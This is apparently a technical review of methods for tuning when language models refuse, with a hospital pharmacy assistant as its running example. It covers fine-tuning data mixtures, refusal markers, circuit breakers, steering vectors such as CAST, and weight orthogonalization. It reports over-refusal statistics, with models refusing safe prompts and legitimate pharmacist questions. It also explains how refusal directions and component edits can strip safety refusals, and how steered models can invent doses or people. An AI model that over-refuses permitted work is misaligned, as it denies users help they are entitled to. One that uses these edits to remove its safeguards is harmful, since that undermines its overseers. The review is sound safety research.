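The hospital needs examples of both kinds of target request: toxic-dose questions with full, correct answers, which its pharmacists would have to write or check, and unrelated requests with short refusals that explain what the assistant is for. It also needs examples to keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged: ordinary pharmacy questions with answers, malicious requests with refusals, and questions about drugs that don't exist with replies that admit ignorance. The last group is needed because safety refusals and admissions of ignorance overlap inside the model, so training it to refuse less could also lead it to invent doses.

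The most useful examples are pairs of requests that look alike but fall on opposite sides of the line:

| Answer | Decline |
|---|---|
| At what blood level does digoxin become toxic in a patient with failing kidneys? | How much digoxin would kill a patient with failing kidneys without raising suspicion? |
| Which of these medicines must stay cold on a flight to Spain? | Which airline has the cheapest flights to Spain? |
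| Draft a letter telling a patient about a new warfarin dose. | Draft a letter applying for a job at another hospital. |

If the training data contained only the right-hand column, the model could lower its loss by refusing anything that mentions digoxin and kidneys together, or any request for a letter. With the left-hand column included, those blanket refusals raise the loss. The hospital should also keep some pairs out of training, because they are the best test of where the boundary ended up.

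### Why refusal examples cause over-refusal

An early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), showed the problem with one-sided data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues trained open-weight models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 unsafe requests, most of them paired with refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 unsafe requests was enough to make the replies much less harmful, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But with 2,000, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts that merely sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. This happened even though the general instructions outnumbered the safety examples ten to one. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data had too few harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

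The same weights process every request, so a change that makes a model more likely to refuse one request also affects how it responds to others it represents similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how likely a small Qwen model was, during training, to refuse a toxic prompt, a prompt that only seemed toxic, and a normal one. Over-refusal appeared early in training. In the paper's tests, training three models on refusals of toxic prompts made them refuse more than 20% of the seemingly toxic ones.

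Refusals can spread well beyond the subject they were trained on. Jain and colleagues took a training set with almost no refusals and added 2,000 of a single type, all responding to questions about events too recent for the model to know or questions whose timing was unclear. Refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to 15%, and refusals of other kinds of doubtful request rose from about 40% to 50%. Adding only 200 examples produced some of this effect. The rates on other questions did not rise when the researchers also added one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal.

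The wording of the refusals may contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from the data that Bianchi and colleagues used, and found that most refusals open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. SFT on these examples trains the model to produce nearly the same opening tokens, no matter what reason follows. That probably makes the opening easy to learn as a general reaction to alarming words.

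### Calibrating the mixture

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a problem similar to the hospital's. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. Before fine-tuning, it refused 9.5% of the manipulative requests. After they trained a LoRA adapter on about 40,000 refusals and nothing else, it refused 84.8%. Its rate of unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks also fell, from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training had covered only politics. But on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, refusals rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent gain in general safety may therefore come from the model refusing almost anything suspicious.

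The next test paired manipulative requests with harmless counterparts. Adding about 5,000 of these counterparts to the training data cut over-refusal on new harmless requests near the refusal boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals of manipulative requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. With 1,539 test requests of each kind, the model answered about 443 more harmless requests and about 64 more manipulative ones. That would probably be a good trade-off for toxic-dose questions at a hospital whose users are all pharmacists, but it might not be on a public website, where more of the askers mean harm.

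López-Ávila and colleagues used a different loss for the harmless examples. Instead of training the model towards a particular answer, they penalised any change in its predictions:

KL = Σ P_old(token) × log(P_old(token) / P_new(token))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero when the new model predicts exactly what the old one did. Minimizing it suits off-target requests, whose treatment should stay the same, but on toxic-dose questions it would preserve the refusals that fine-tuning is meant to remove.

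The source of the answers also mattered. When the researchers replaced harmless answers from another dataset with answers Qwen3-8B had written, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe replies. They checked only the new answers with a classifier, so the source may not explain the whole difference. For the hospital, this suggests using the model's own answers wherever they are already good, and saving the pharmacists' time for the questions it refuses.

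Automatic data collection tends to lose the examples that matter most. Qwen3-8B failed to write a suitable refusal on the first attempt for 19.9% of prompts, and a pipeline that drops failures would train only on the easier ones. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%. The same problem affects answers to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals). *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) drew four replies to each such prompt and kept the prompt if at least one reply was an answer. The model refused 17.5% of the time, so if refusals were random, fewer than one prompt in a thousand would have been refused all four times. About 9% were, which means the model refused certain prompts consistently and the data left them out. An operator would have to get answers to those prompts another way.

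Simply adding more harmless examples has limited value. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MOSAIC* that going beyond one harmless example per refusal reduced over-refusal very little. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), which compared 19 versions of a model, also found that one-sided mixtures meant to extend the refusal boundary distort it instead. Together with the results on matched pairs, these findings suggest that effort is better spent on finding examples close to the boundary. The best evidence for this comes from one political topic and mostly one model, so the hospital can't assume the same rates for medicine.

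### Adjusting refusals after training

With ordinary SFT, an operator that wants a slightly different refusal rate has to change the mixture and train again. Jain and colleagues looked for a way around this. They put a special marker at the start of each training reply, one for refusals and another for answers, so that the model learned to produce the right marker before replying. The probability of the refusal marker then serves as a score, and the software inserts that marker whenever

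P(refusal marker | request) > T

Lowering the threshold T produces more refusals, and raising it produces fewer.

Separate markers for different reasons to refuse allow finer control. In one test on Llama-3-8B with five categories, the researchers lowered the threshold for two categories in which the model refused too rarely. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while false refusals of similar but acceptable requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A single marker for all refusals, used with the same threshold, gave a false refusal rate of 22.8%. The pharmacy assistant could have one marker for unrelated requests and another for dangerous ones, and the hospital could lower the threshold for the first without changing the second.

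The answering marker doesn't guarantee an answer, and 46 of the 323 replies that began with it were refusals. Some requests also fit several refusal categories. A request for investment advice might be refusable because the model lacks current prices or because it lacks information about the user's finances, so the model may still refuse under one category after the marker for the other is switched off. The software must also prevent users from supplying the answering marker themselves.

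Peng and colleagues developed the idea in another direction. They left the model's weights alone and trained up to five vectors per category, which the software places in front of the request as if they were words. Including a category's vectors makes the model refuse that category, and leaving them out restores its usual behaviour. They tried this on subjects that a service for minors might restrict, such as alcohol and betting. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with one and with four categories switched on, were:

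| Method | Correct refusals, one / four categories | False refusals, one / four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 76.7% / 44.5% | 10.2% / 13.9% |
| SFT with LoRA | 99.4% / 98.9% | 7.3% / 6.1% |
| Five vectors per category | 99.8% / 100.0% | 4.3% / 1.8% |

The vectors had to be trained in combination, because vectors trained separately interfered with one another when used together. Adding a new category later hardly affected the existing ones. However, the harmless test requests were unrelated to the restricted subjects, so these rates don't show how well the method separates near-identical requests. The method can only turn each category on or off, whereas refusal markers allow gradual adjustment, and it can only add refusals, not remove them.

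Markers may also help with the methods that work inside the model. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that another 2026 project fine-tuned a model with category markers, obtained a separate internal direction for each category, and used those directions to control several kinds of refusal.

### Circuit breakers

The methods described so far train what the model writes. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained its internal representations directly in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. An ordinary refusal replaces a harmful reply, but a user who gets past the refusal's opening may still reach the harmful content. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal states from which the model would write that content, however the user reached them.

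The training uses two sets of texts. One contains the harmful material to block, and the other contains conversations whose treatment should stay the same. Let h_old(x) be the representation of a text x in a frozen copy of the original model, and h_new(x) its representation in the model under training, which has a LoRA adapter. The first loss term applies to the harmful texts:

L_push = max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x)))

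Training turns the new representation away from the old one until they are at right angles, where the cosine is zero and the pushing stops. The second term applies to the texts to be preserved:

L_keep = ‖h_old(x) − h_new(x)‖

This term is the distance between the two representations, so it penalises any movement. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two terms. All the weight is on the pushing term at the start, and it shifts steadily until both terms have equal weight at the end.

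If a model already refuses well, pairing harmful requests with refusals in the harmful set would damage its refusals during training. Zou and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful replies in that set and added normal refusals to the set to be preserved. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate across ten tests, nine of which used deliberate attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The score on the MT-Bench conversation test changed only from 8.05 to 8.00.

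The loss specifies only where the representation should not be, so the model may break off into incoherent text where an operator would prefer a polite refusal. That may be acceptable for a request about an undetectable poison, but a pharmacist who asks about holidays should get a sentence explaining what the assistant is for. Circuit breakers also do not loosen refusals, so the hospital could use them only alongside another method.

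### SFT, reasoning and preference training compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusals on three open-weight base models, which have had no training as assistants. The first was plain SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), used replies that first work through why a request is safe or harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), learns from better and worse replies, as DPO does, but combines the preference step with SFT and needs no frozen copy of the model. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, because it needs pairs of replies.

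Each cell in the table shows the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that succeeded, followed by the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Ra-SFT | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
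| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

SFT did badly on both measures. ORPO blocked the most attacks, and Ra-SFT caused the least over-refusal in Gemma and Qwen. This ranking may not carry over to an operator's task, though. When Peng and colleagues used ORPO to add restricted subjects to a model that was already an assistant, the result was 79.8% correct refusals and 29.1% false ones, much worse than with SFT.

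Nguyen and colleagues then asked whether each method met three aims. The first was that refusal should not depend on only a few components, because anyone who can alter the model could easily disable them. To test this, they replaced one component's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless prompt and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was a single attention head, which worked against refusal. Ra-SFT made refusal depend heavily on one block in a late layer, while ORPO spread refusal across more components. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal evenly, but Ra-SFT did not. In Qwen, a few late blocks dominated with every method.

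The second aim was to gain safety without losing ability. On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after Ra-SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, where guessing would give 25%. Gemma scored about 53%, 42% and 45%, in the same order. Unlike Llama and Gemma, Qwen scored highest after Ra-SFT, at 64.5%. With so few questions, each score could be off by about seven points. Ra-SFT can also require more computation per reply, because the model may write out its reasoning first.

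The third aim was to make the behaviour correctable afterwards with small, targeted edits. Adding a vector to Gemma's activations after ORPO cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while successful attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The same kind of edit in Qwen after SFT cut over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0%, but successful attacks rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. In Llama, steering towards refusal destroyed the model's ability to answer MMLU questions. The most local edits, to a single attention head, failed in both models where the researchers tried them.

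No method met all three aims across nine trained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, but this doesn't prove that the aims conflict. The steering results come from single runs, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to an answer between two runs of the same model. The importance of each aim also depends on the operator. A hospital that keeps the model on its own guarded servers has less to fear from someone disabling a few components than from the assistant refusing its pharmacists' legitimate requests. It might accept refusal behavior concentrated in a few components in exchange for fewer false refusals. A developer that publishes its weights could not make that choice so easily.

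## Steering vectors: changing refusals while the model runs

Fine-tuning affects every request because it changes the model's weights. With steering, the operator's software instead adds a vector to the residual stream while the model processes a request, and it can adjust the vector's strength or leave it out for each request. The hospital could run its pharmacy assistant with one vector for pharmacists and another for office staff. However, a vector that makes a model refuse more tends to make it refuse more of everything, so much of the research since 2024 has looked for ways to limit the effect to target requests.

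### Finding a vector and adding it

To build a refusal vector, researchers run the model on some texts that lead it to refuse and others that lead it to answer. They record the residual stream h at a chosen layer and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean[h(refuse)] − mean[h(answer)]

While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of v to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it towards answering. The larger α is in either direction, the harder the push. Researchers often scale v to length 1, so that the size of α is the distance the activations move.

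Suppose the hospital uses such a vector to make its assistant refuse holiday questions. The product h·v measures how far a request already lies in the direction of refusal, and steering changes it to

h′·v = h·v + α

because v·v = 1. As a simplification, say the model refuses whenever this number exceeds 6. A question about storing insulin lies at 1, a holiday question at 3, and a question about the signs of an overdose, which the model answers with some caution, at 4. With α = 4 these become 5, 7 and 8. The assistant now refuses the holiday question, as the hospital wanted, but it also refuses the overdose question. No value of α can avoid this. Steering moves every request by the same distance, so it can't change their order, and the overdose question started out closer to refusal than the holiday question did.

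Too small an α has no visible effect, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the model's output collapsed into repetition at high strengths. A refusal-phrase counter agreed with an independent judge on only 60% of the 20 completions at the second-highest strength and 50% of the 20 at the highest. The repetitive text contained no refusal phrases, so the counter scored it as not refusing. An operator who raised α while watching only a phrase count might think the model had become more willing to answer when its output had stopped making sense.

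The choice of texts also matters, because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to refusal. If the refused texts are terse commands and the answered ones are polite questions, v will partly encode politeness. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) classifies the other choices researchers make. They may record activations from the request alone, the request with a reply, or a reply alone, and they may read them at the last token or average over all tokens.

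Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced the unwanted differences by using pairs of requests that share a template. In one pair, both requests ask who wrote a novel, but one names a real novel and the other an invented one. Vectors from 64 such pairs changed the behaviour of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, more than vectors from unrelated sets of requests did. But the test requests came from the same templates and sources as the matched pairs, which may have favoured the vectors from those pairs. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and in the early layers it often garbled the text.

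### Conditional steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a test for whether to steer. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal, as before. The condition vector c represents a class of requests, such as those that are harmful or about health. The software adds v only when the model's activations match c closely enough.

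For the behaviour vector, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. Both sides of a pair use the same instruction, so the contrast is between starting to refuse and starting to comply. For the condition vector, they contrasted requests inside the class with requests outside it and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each request. For both vectors, they centred the activations separately at each layer and took the direction of greatest variation, instead of subtracting averages.

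When a request arrives, the software projects h onto c:

p = (h·c / c·c) c

This is the part of h that lies along c. The software then computes the cosine similarity between h and p. In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), then p = (3, 0) and the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. (In practice the researchers also squash the numbers in p before comparing, which made the test more predictable.) The full rule is

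h′ = h + f αv

where f is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Once a request passes the test, the software adds v at every later step of the reply.

In some layers, requests in the class have a lower similarity than other requests, so the comparison must be reversed. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the software checked for harmful requests at layer 7 and added v when the similarity was below 0.048. An automatic search chose the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that together best separated the two classes in the training data. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and the search takes up most of that time.

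Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table shows how often three of their seven models refused before and after conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

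Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and without steering it refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Adding v without the condition made all seven models refuse more prompts of both kinds.

When few requests deserve refusal, even a low rate of false refusals can produce more wrong refusals than right ones. Suppose the steered Hermes 2 Pro receives 1,000 requests and should refuse 20 of them. At the measured rates, it refuses 0.833 × 20 ≈ 17 of those 20 and 0.024 × 980 ≈ 24 of the others, so more than half of its refusals are wrong. Without steering, it would have made about 4 right refusals and 10 wrong ones. Steering therefore adds about 13 right refusals and 14 wrong ones, which may be worthwhile if the 20 requests are dangerous but not if they are only off-topic. The balance improves when more requests deserve refusal: if 200 of the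 1,000 were off-topic and the rates stayed the same, the model would make about 167 right refusals and 19 wrong ones.

The rates may be optimistic. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and were not specially selected to sound alarming. A pharmacist's questions about overdoses would be much harder to tell apart from harmful requests. The harmful training and test prompts also covered the same 45 categories.

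### Rules joined by "or" and "not"

Several condition vectors can work together. For a model that should refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, the software adds v if

similarity to c(hate) > θ(hate) or similarity to c(legal) > θ(legal)

Each condition has its own threshold, and the software may check each at a different layer. Reversing the comparison with the threshold negates the condition, so the rule "if not health, then refuse" limits a model to questions about health. An operator can scope a model this way by describing only the allowed subject, without listing everything else people might ask about.

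To test such rules, Lee and colleagues took 1,300 ordinary prompts and rewrote each to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or the planning of a crime. They used 700 prompts per category to build the vectors and 500 to test them. Models restricted to one category also refused requests from four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and financial advice. The restriction worked better when the permitted subject was further in meaning from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech, which was done only as a test, blocked other subjects more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions. In most categories, CAST also did better than telling the model in its prompt what to answer and what to refuse.

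For the pharmacy assistant, a rule of "if not pharmacy, then refuse" would probably catch most requests for holiday plans, but it may miss questions about diet, pets' medicines or laboratory chemicals, which are much closer to pharmacy. It may also wrongly refuse a mixed request such as "Which of these medicines must stay cold on a flight to Spain?", because the condition vector comes from an average over all the words of a request, including those about travel.

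The hospital can make the rule stricter or looser by moving θ, without building new vectors, much as Jain and colleagues adjusted the threshold for their refusal markers. Lee and colleagues mention this possibility but do not explore it. Adding examples helps less than in fine-tuning, because performance soon levels off. The researchers suggest this is because CAST relies on distinctions the model already makes. If a model hardly distinguishes pharmacy from veterinary medicine, more examples are unlikely to produce a good condition vector, but fine-tuning could teach it the distinction.

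CAST can also reduce refusals in a chosen category by reversing the sign of v when the condition holds. The hospital needs fewer refusals on toxic doses and more on unrelated requests, so it would have to use both signs at once. Lee and colleagues found that combining them can weaken the added refusals, because the rules may conflict.

### Changing refusals on one subject

In *Refusal Steering*, researchers at the company Multiverse Computing used steering without a condition to try to make Chinese open-weight models less reluctant to discuss Chinese politics. They built vectors from political prompts that the models refused and other prompts that they answered, gave less weight to directions in which the answered prompts vary widely, and steered away from refusal. To check whether other refusals survived, they used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts that a model should always refuse.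 The table shows refusal rates before and after steering.

| Model | Political prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen3-Next, 4 billion, reasoning | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Next, 4 billion, instruct | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

The largest model discussed politics far more readily but still refused 99 of the 100 harmful prompts. In the 4-billion-parameter instruct model, which answers without reasoning first, refusals of harmful prompts fell by nearly half. The researchers believe the largest model represents different kinds of refusal separately, so a vector can change one kind alone, while the small models compress them into similar representations.

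This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. The large model also has a different architecture, and the two small models are the same size yet differ by 23 points in how often they refused harmful prompts after steering. The researchers tried eight versions of the method on the large model, with different formulas and training examples, and tested only the best one on the small models. With the other seven, the large model refused between 81% and 92% of harmful prompts. Greater size may therefore make selective steering possible but not easy. The best version also lowered the refusal rate for political prompts below the 30 to 40% that the researchers had considered reasonable, given that some of those prompts could count as incitement.

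The choice of examples seems to have mattered. With the same formula but only prompts about China as examples, the large model still refused 47% of the political test prompts and 90% of the harmful ones. The better version also used prompts the model answered about mathematics, programming and everyday conversation. An operator that wants to change refusals on one subject should probably include many kinds of requests on other subjects among its examples, as it would in fine-tuning.

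The researchers then reversed the vector's sign to make the large model avoid politics altogether. Before steering, it refused 25% of a set of questions about politics around the world. Steering raised this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on 100 general prompts, and to 72% with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. But when they pushed political refusals towards 100%, the model declined most general prompts too. They suggest adding a condition like the one in CAST for any serious use. The pharmacy assistant should refuse nearly all unrelated requests, and an unconditional vector strong enough to achieve that would also make it decline most of the questions it should answer.

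The study measured how often the models answered but didn't check whether the answers were correct. Steering adds no new knowledge to a model, so an assistant that stops refusing questions about toxic doses may give a wrong dose.

### Is refusal one direction or many?

A vector's ability to change one kind of refusal without changing others depends partly on how models represent refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it from the residual stream suppressed their refusals of harmful ones. Two papers from 2026 examined whether this holds for refusals in general.

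*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks that a language model can't perform. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and some pairs almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on which requests the models refused. Before steering, Gemma-2-9B refused half of the test requests it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Steering raised these rates to 92–100% and 93–100%, respectively. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ in effect, but the two rates also rose together at lower steering strengths.

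The wording did change with the direction. A direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and one from incomplete questions produced terse expressions of confusion. To explain this, the researchers analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe each activation using only a few features from a large set. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular subjects or styles. Each direction contains much of the core, so adding any of them strengthens refusal in general.

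In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions it takes to control refusal. They steered with one, two, three or five directions at once. They counted a number as sufficient if it let them both induce and suppress refusals while the text stayed coherent, and if adding more directions helped little. For refusals from safety training, one direction was enough in both models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and several different directions each worked about equally well.

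They got a very different result for what they call refusal in general contexts. They prompted a model to write two replies to each harmless question, one refusing and one answering, and built directions from these pairs. Even five such directions did not control refusals reliably. Trying to suppress refusals this way had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Directions from safety refusals also did little to stop the models refusing when they were instructed to decline everything.

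The two papers agree that many different directions can induce refusals, but differ on how far one mechanism covers refusals unrelated to safety. The February paper found a substantial common component. Even with the safety direction removed, though, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests, which is consistent with the October paper's finding that a safety direction does not cover all refusals. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about definitions, since declining a question because it makes no sense is different from declining because instructions forbid helping.

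If the hospital's system prompt tells the assistant to decline holiday questions, those refusals resemble the instructed kind, so a vector that weakens safety refusals might leave them mostly intact. But the only instruction Wang and colleagues tested on harmless requests was to refuse everything, so the hospital would have to check whether this holds for an instruction to refuse only certain topics.

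A greater concern is that steering a model away from refusals may also make it less likely to admit ignorance. Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for safety, missing knowledge and ambiguous questions, and found that steering along one could affect the others. In one example, they asked Qwen3-4B who played an invented character in a film. The unsteered model gave an uncertain answer, but when steered away from safety refusals, it named an actress who doesn't exist. They warn that a change meant to reduce excessive caution may also weaken safety.

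The size of the overlap is uncertain. Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.19 between the safety and missing-knowledge directions that worked best for steering, while Son and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues matched the topic and wording across the two kinds of refusal, whereas Itai and colleagues took the two kinds from unrelated datasets. The studies also used different models and layers. Even a similarity of 0.19 matters, because moving the model ten units along one direction also moves it about two units along the other.

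Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a part specific to the type of refusal. Adding the specific part shifted the model's stated reason towards a lack of knowledge in one case and safety in the other. They suggest that selective control probably requires acting on the mechanisms in the last layers, where the reasons separate, but they haven't shown that this can change one kind of refusal without changing the other.

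Choosing a more specific steering direction is therefore unlikely to be enough for an operator that wants to change refusals on only one subject in a model of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The direction may change how the model refuses more than what it refuses. Steering only when a request belongs to a chosen class avoids part of the problem, because the software leaves other requests alone. The side effects remain within the class, including invented doses for drugs the assistant doesn't know, because questions about those drugs are toxic-dose questions too.

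### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this can weaken simple steering. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested steering on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. When the model had already written its reasoning without steering, a vector applied to the final answer often failed to reverse a refusal. The vector was more effective when no reasoning came before the answer, so the reasoning was helping to maintain the refusal. This is probably because the model attends to its reasoning as it writes the answer, so any grounds for declining set out there keep influencing the answer while the vector pushes the other way.

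This resistance was much weaker when steering also acted on the reasoning, so it offers limited protection against someone who controls the whole model. This weakness also explains why other researchers have steered reasoning models successfully. Qwen3-4B can run with or without reasoning, and Itai and colleagues found that steering had nearly the same pattern of effects in both modes, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. Their vector changed the reasoning as well as the answer. For example, after they added the direction for ambiguous questions, the model generated reasoning that identified a question as ambiguous, followed by a request for the user to clarify it.

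An operator that adds refusals to a reasoning model should therefore apply the vector from the start of the reasoning and judge the final answers. If the operator steers only the answer, the model may still give a holiday plan because it has already worked one out in its reasoning.

### Finer control over when and what to steer

CAST adds either the full vector or nothing. Later methods make the choice more gradual. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer varies the strength of steering with the request, SafeSwitch uses a trained detector to decide when to steer, and AlphaSteer learns a change that should leave harmless requests almost untouched. *ALTSTEER* itself steers towards a constructive alternative as well as a refusal. This would suit a pharmacy assistant that turns down a question about holidays and then reminds the user what it can help with.

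Another refinement is to steer only part of the residual stream. In Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, the rule for each number hᵢ in the vector h is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α g mᵢ vᵢ

Here g controls whether to steer at the current token, as in CAST, and mᵢ is 1 or 0 and controls whether to change the i-th number. Two tests set mᵢ. The first, done in advance, excludes numbers whose values don't differ reliably between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The second runs at every token and excludes numbers whose current value already looks more like the wanted behaviour, because pushing them further would disturb the model without helping.

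Fereidouni and colleagues used this to reduce toxic text. Gemma-3-4B produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering and 3.70% with CAST. Adding the two tests to CAST lowered the rate to 2.14%. With a different method for setting g, which varies the strength gradually, the tests lowered the rate from 3.52% to 0.48%. All of these settings stayed within the same limit on lost ability. They did not test refusals, where the gain may be smaller. The refusal vector in *Refusal Steering* was spread over many numbers, with the ten largest making up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, so the software may be able to skip fewer of them safely.

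### Refusals that depend on an image

The meaning of a request may also depend on a picture. If a pharmacist photographs a packet and asks "How much of this is too much?", a model can't tell from the text alone whether the packet contains medicine or weedkiller. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed CR-VLM, a method for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They call their aim configurable refusal. Their example is a question about trading bitcoin, which a model might have to refuse in one country and answer in another.

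Many of these models have had little safety training, and telling them to refuse often fails, so activations recorded under such an instruction may contain hardly any signal of refusal. Yang and colleagues therefore attached the opening of a refusal, such as "Sorry,", to each out-of-scope request and recorded the activations from that. They then trained a small network to predict the change that each request needs, while the main model's weights stayed fixed. Training pushes out-of-scope requests towards refusal and penalises any change to in-scope ones. A further loss term keeps the two kinds of change apart:

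L = cos²(average change out of scope, average change in scope)

It is zero when the two average changes are at right angles. Another term encourages the network to respond to the image as well as the words.

The tests used school and university questions with pictures. In each test, one subject was in scope, and the model had to refuse questions from the others. For each subject, the researchers trained on 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions and tested on the same number of each. The table shows human-judged results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each cell gives the share of out-of-scope questions the model refused, then the share of in-scope questions it refused.

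| Method | Biology in scope | Mathematics in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% / 0.0% | 18.0% / 35.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 54.0% / 0.0% | 23.5% / 2.0% |
| Plain steering vector | 0.0% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 34.5% |
| CR-VLM | 95.0% / 0.5% | 97.0% / 9.5% |

With mathematics in scope, the plain vector made the model refuse permitted and forbidden questions at about the same rate, the same problem as in text models. CR-VLM needs the term that keeps the two changes apart. Without it, the same model refused 80.5% to 100% of in-scope questions, depending on the subject, compared with at most 9.5% when the term was included.

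CR-VLM refused more out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons across four models. Where fine-tuning refused more, it sometimes also refused many in-scope questions. With art theory in scope, a fine-tuned InstructBLIP refused 98.0% of out-of-scope questions and 46.5% of in-scope ones, while CR-VLM refused 85.0% and 2.5%. However, the tests put the other methods at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning had only a few hundred examples to learn from, and LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023, so their failure to follow a policy in the prompt is weak evidence about current models. School subjects also differ from one another far more than a safe question about a medicine differs from a dangerous one.

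## Weight orthogonalization: a permanent edit along one direction

A steering vector has an effect only while the operator's software adds it. Weight orthogonalization edits the model's weights so that its components write less, or nothing, along a chosen direction of the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the edit in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Applied in full to a general refusal direction, it can remove a model's safety refusals. Operators can use it more narrowly, either to reduce false refusals while keeping warranted ones or, with the edit reversed, to strengthen refusals.

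### Removing a share of one direction

Each layer of a transformer contains components that add their outputs to the residual stream. As its last step, such a component multiplies its internal activations z by a weight matrix W, which gives the output Wz. Let d be a direction of length 1, and let a be a number from 0 to 1. The edit replaces W with

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

Here dᵀW is a row of numbers showing how strongly each entry of z contributes to the output along d. Multiplying d by that row gives the part of W that writes along d, and the edit subtracts a fraction a of it. At a = 1, the component can no longer write along d. The columns of W′ are then orthogonal (at right angles) to d, which gives the method its name. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) give this general form, which allows partial or complete removal, in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*

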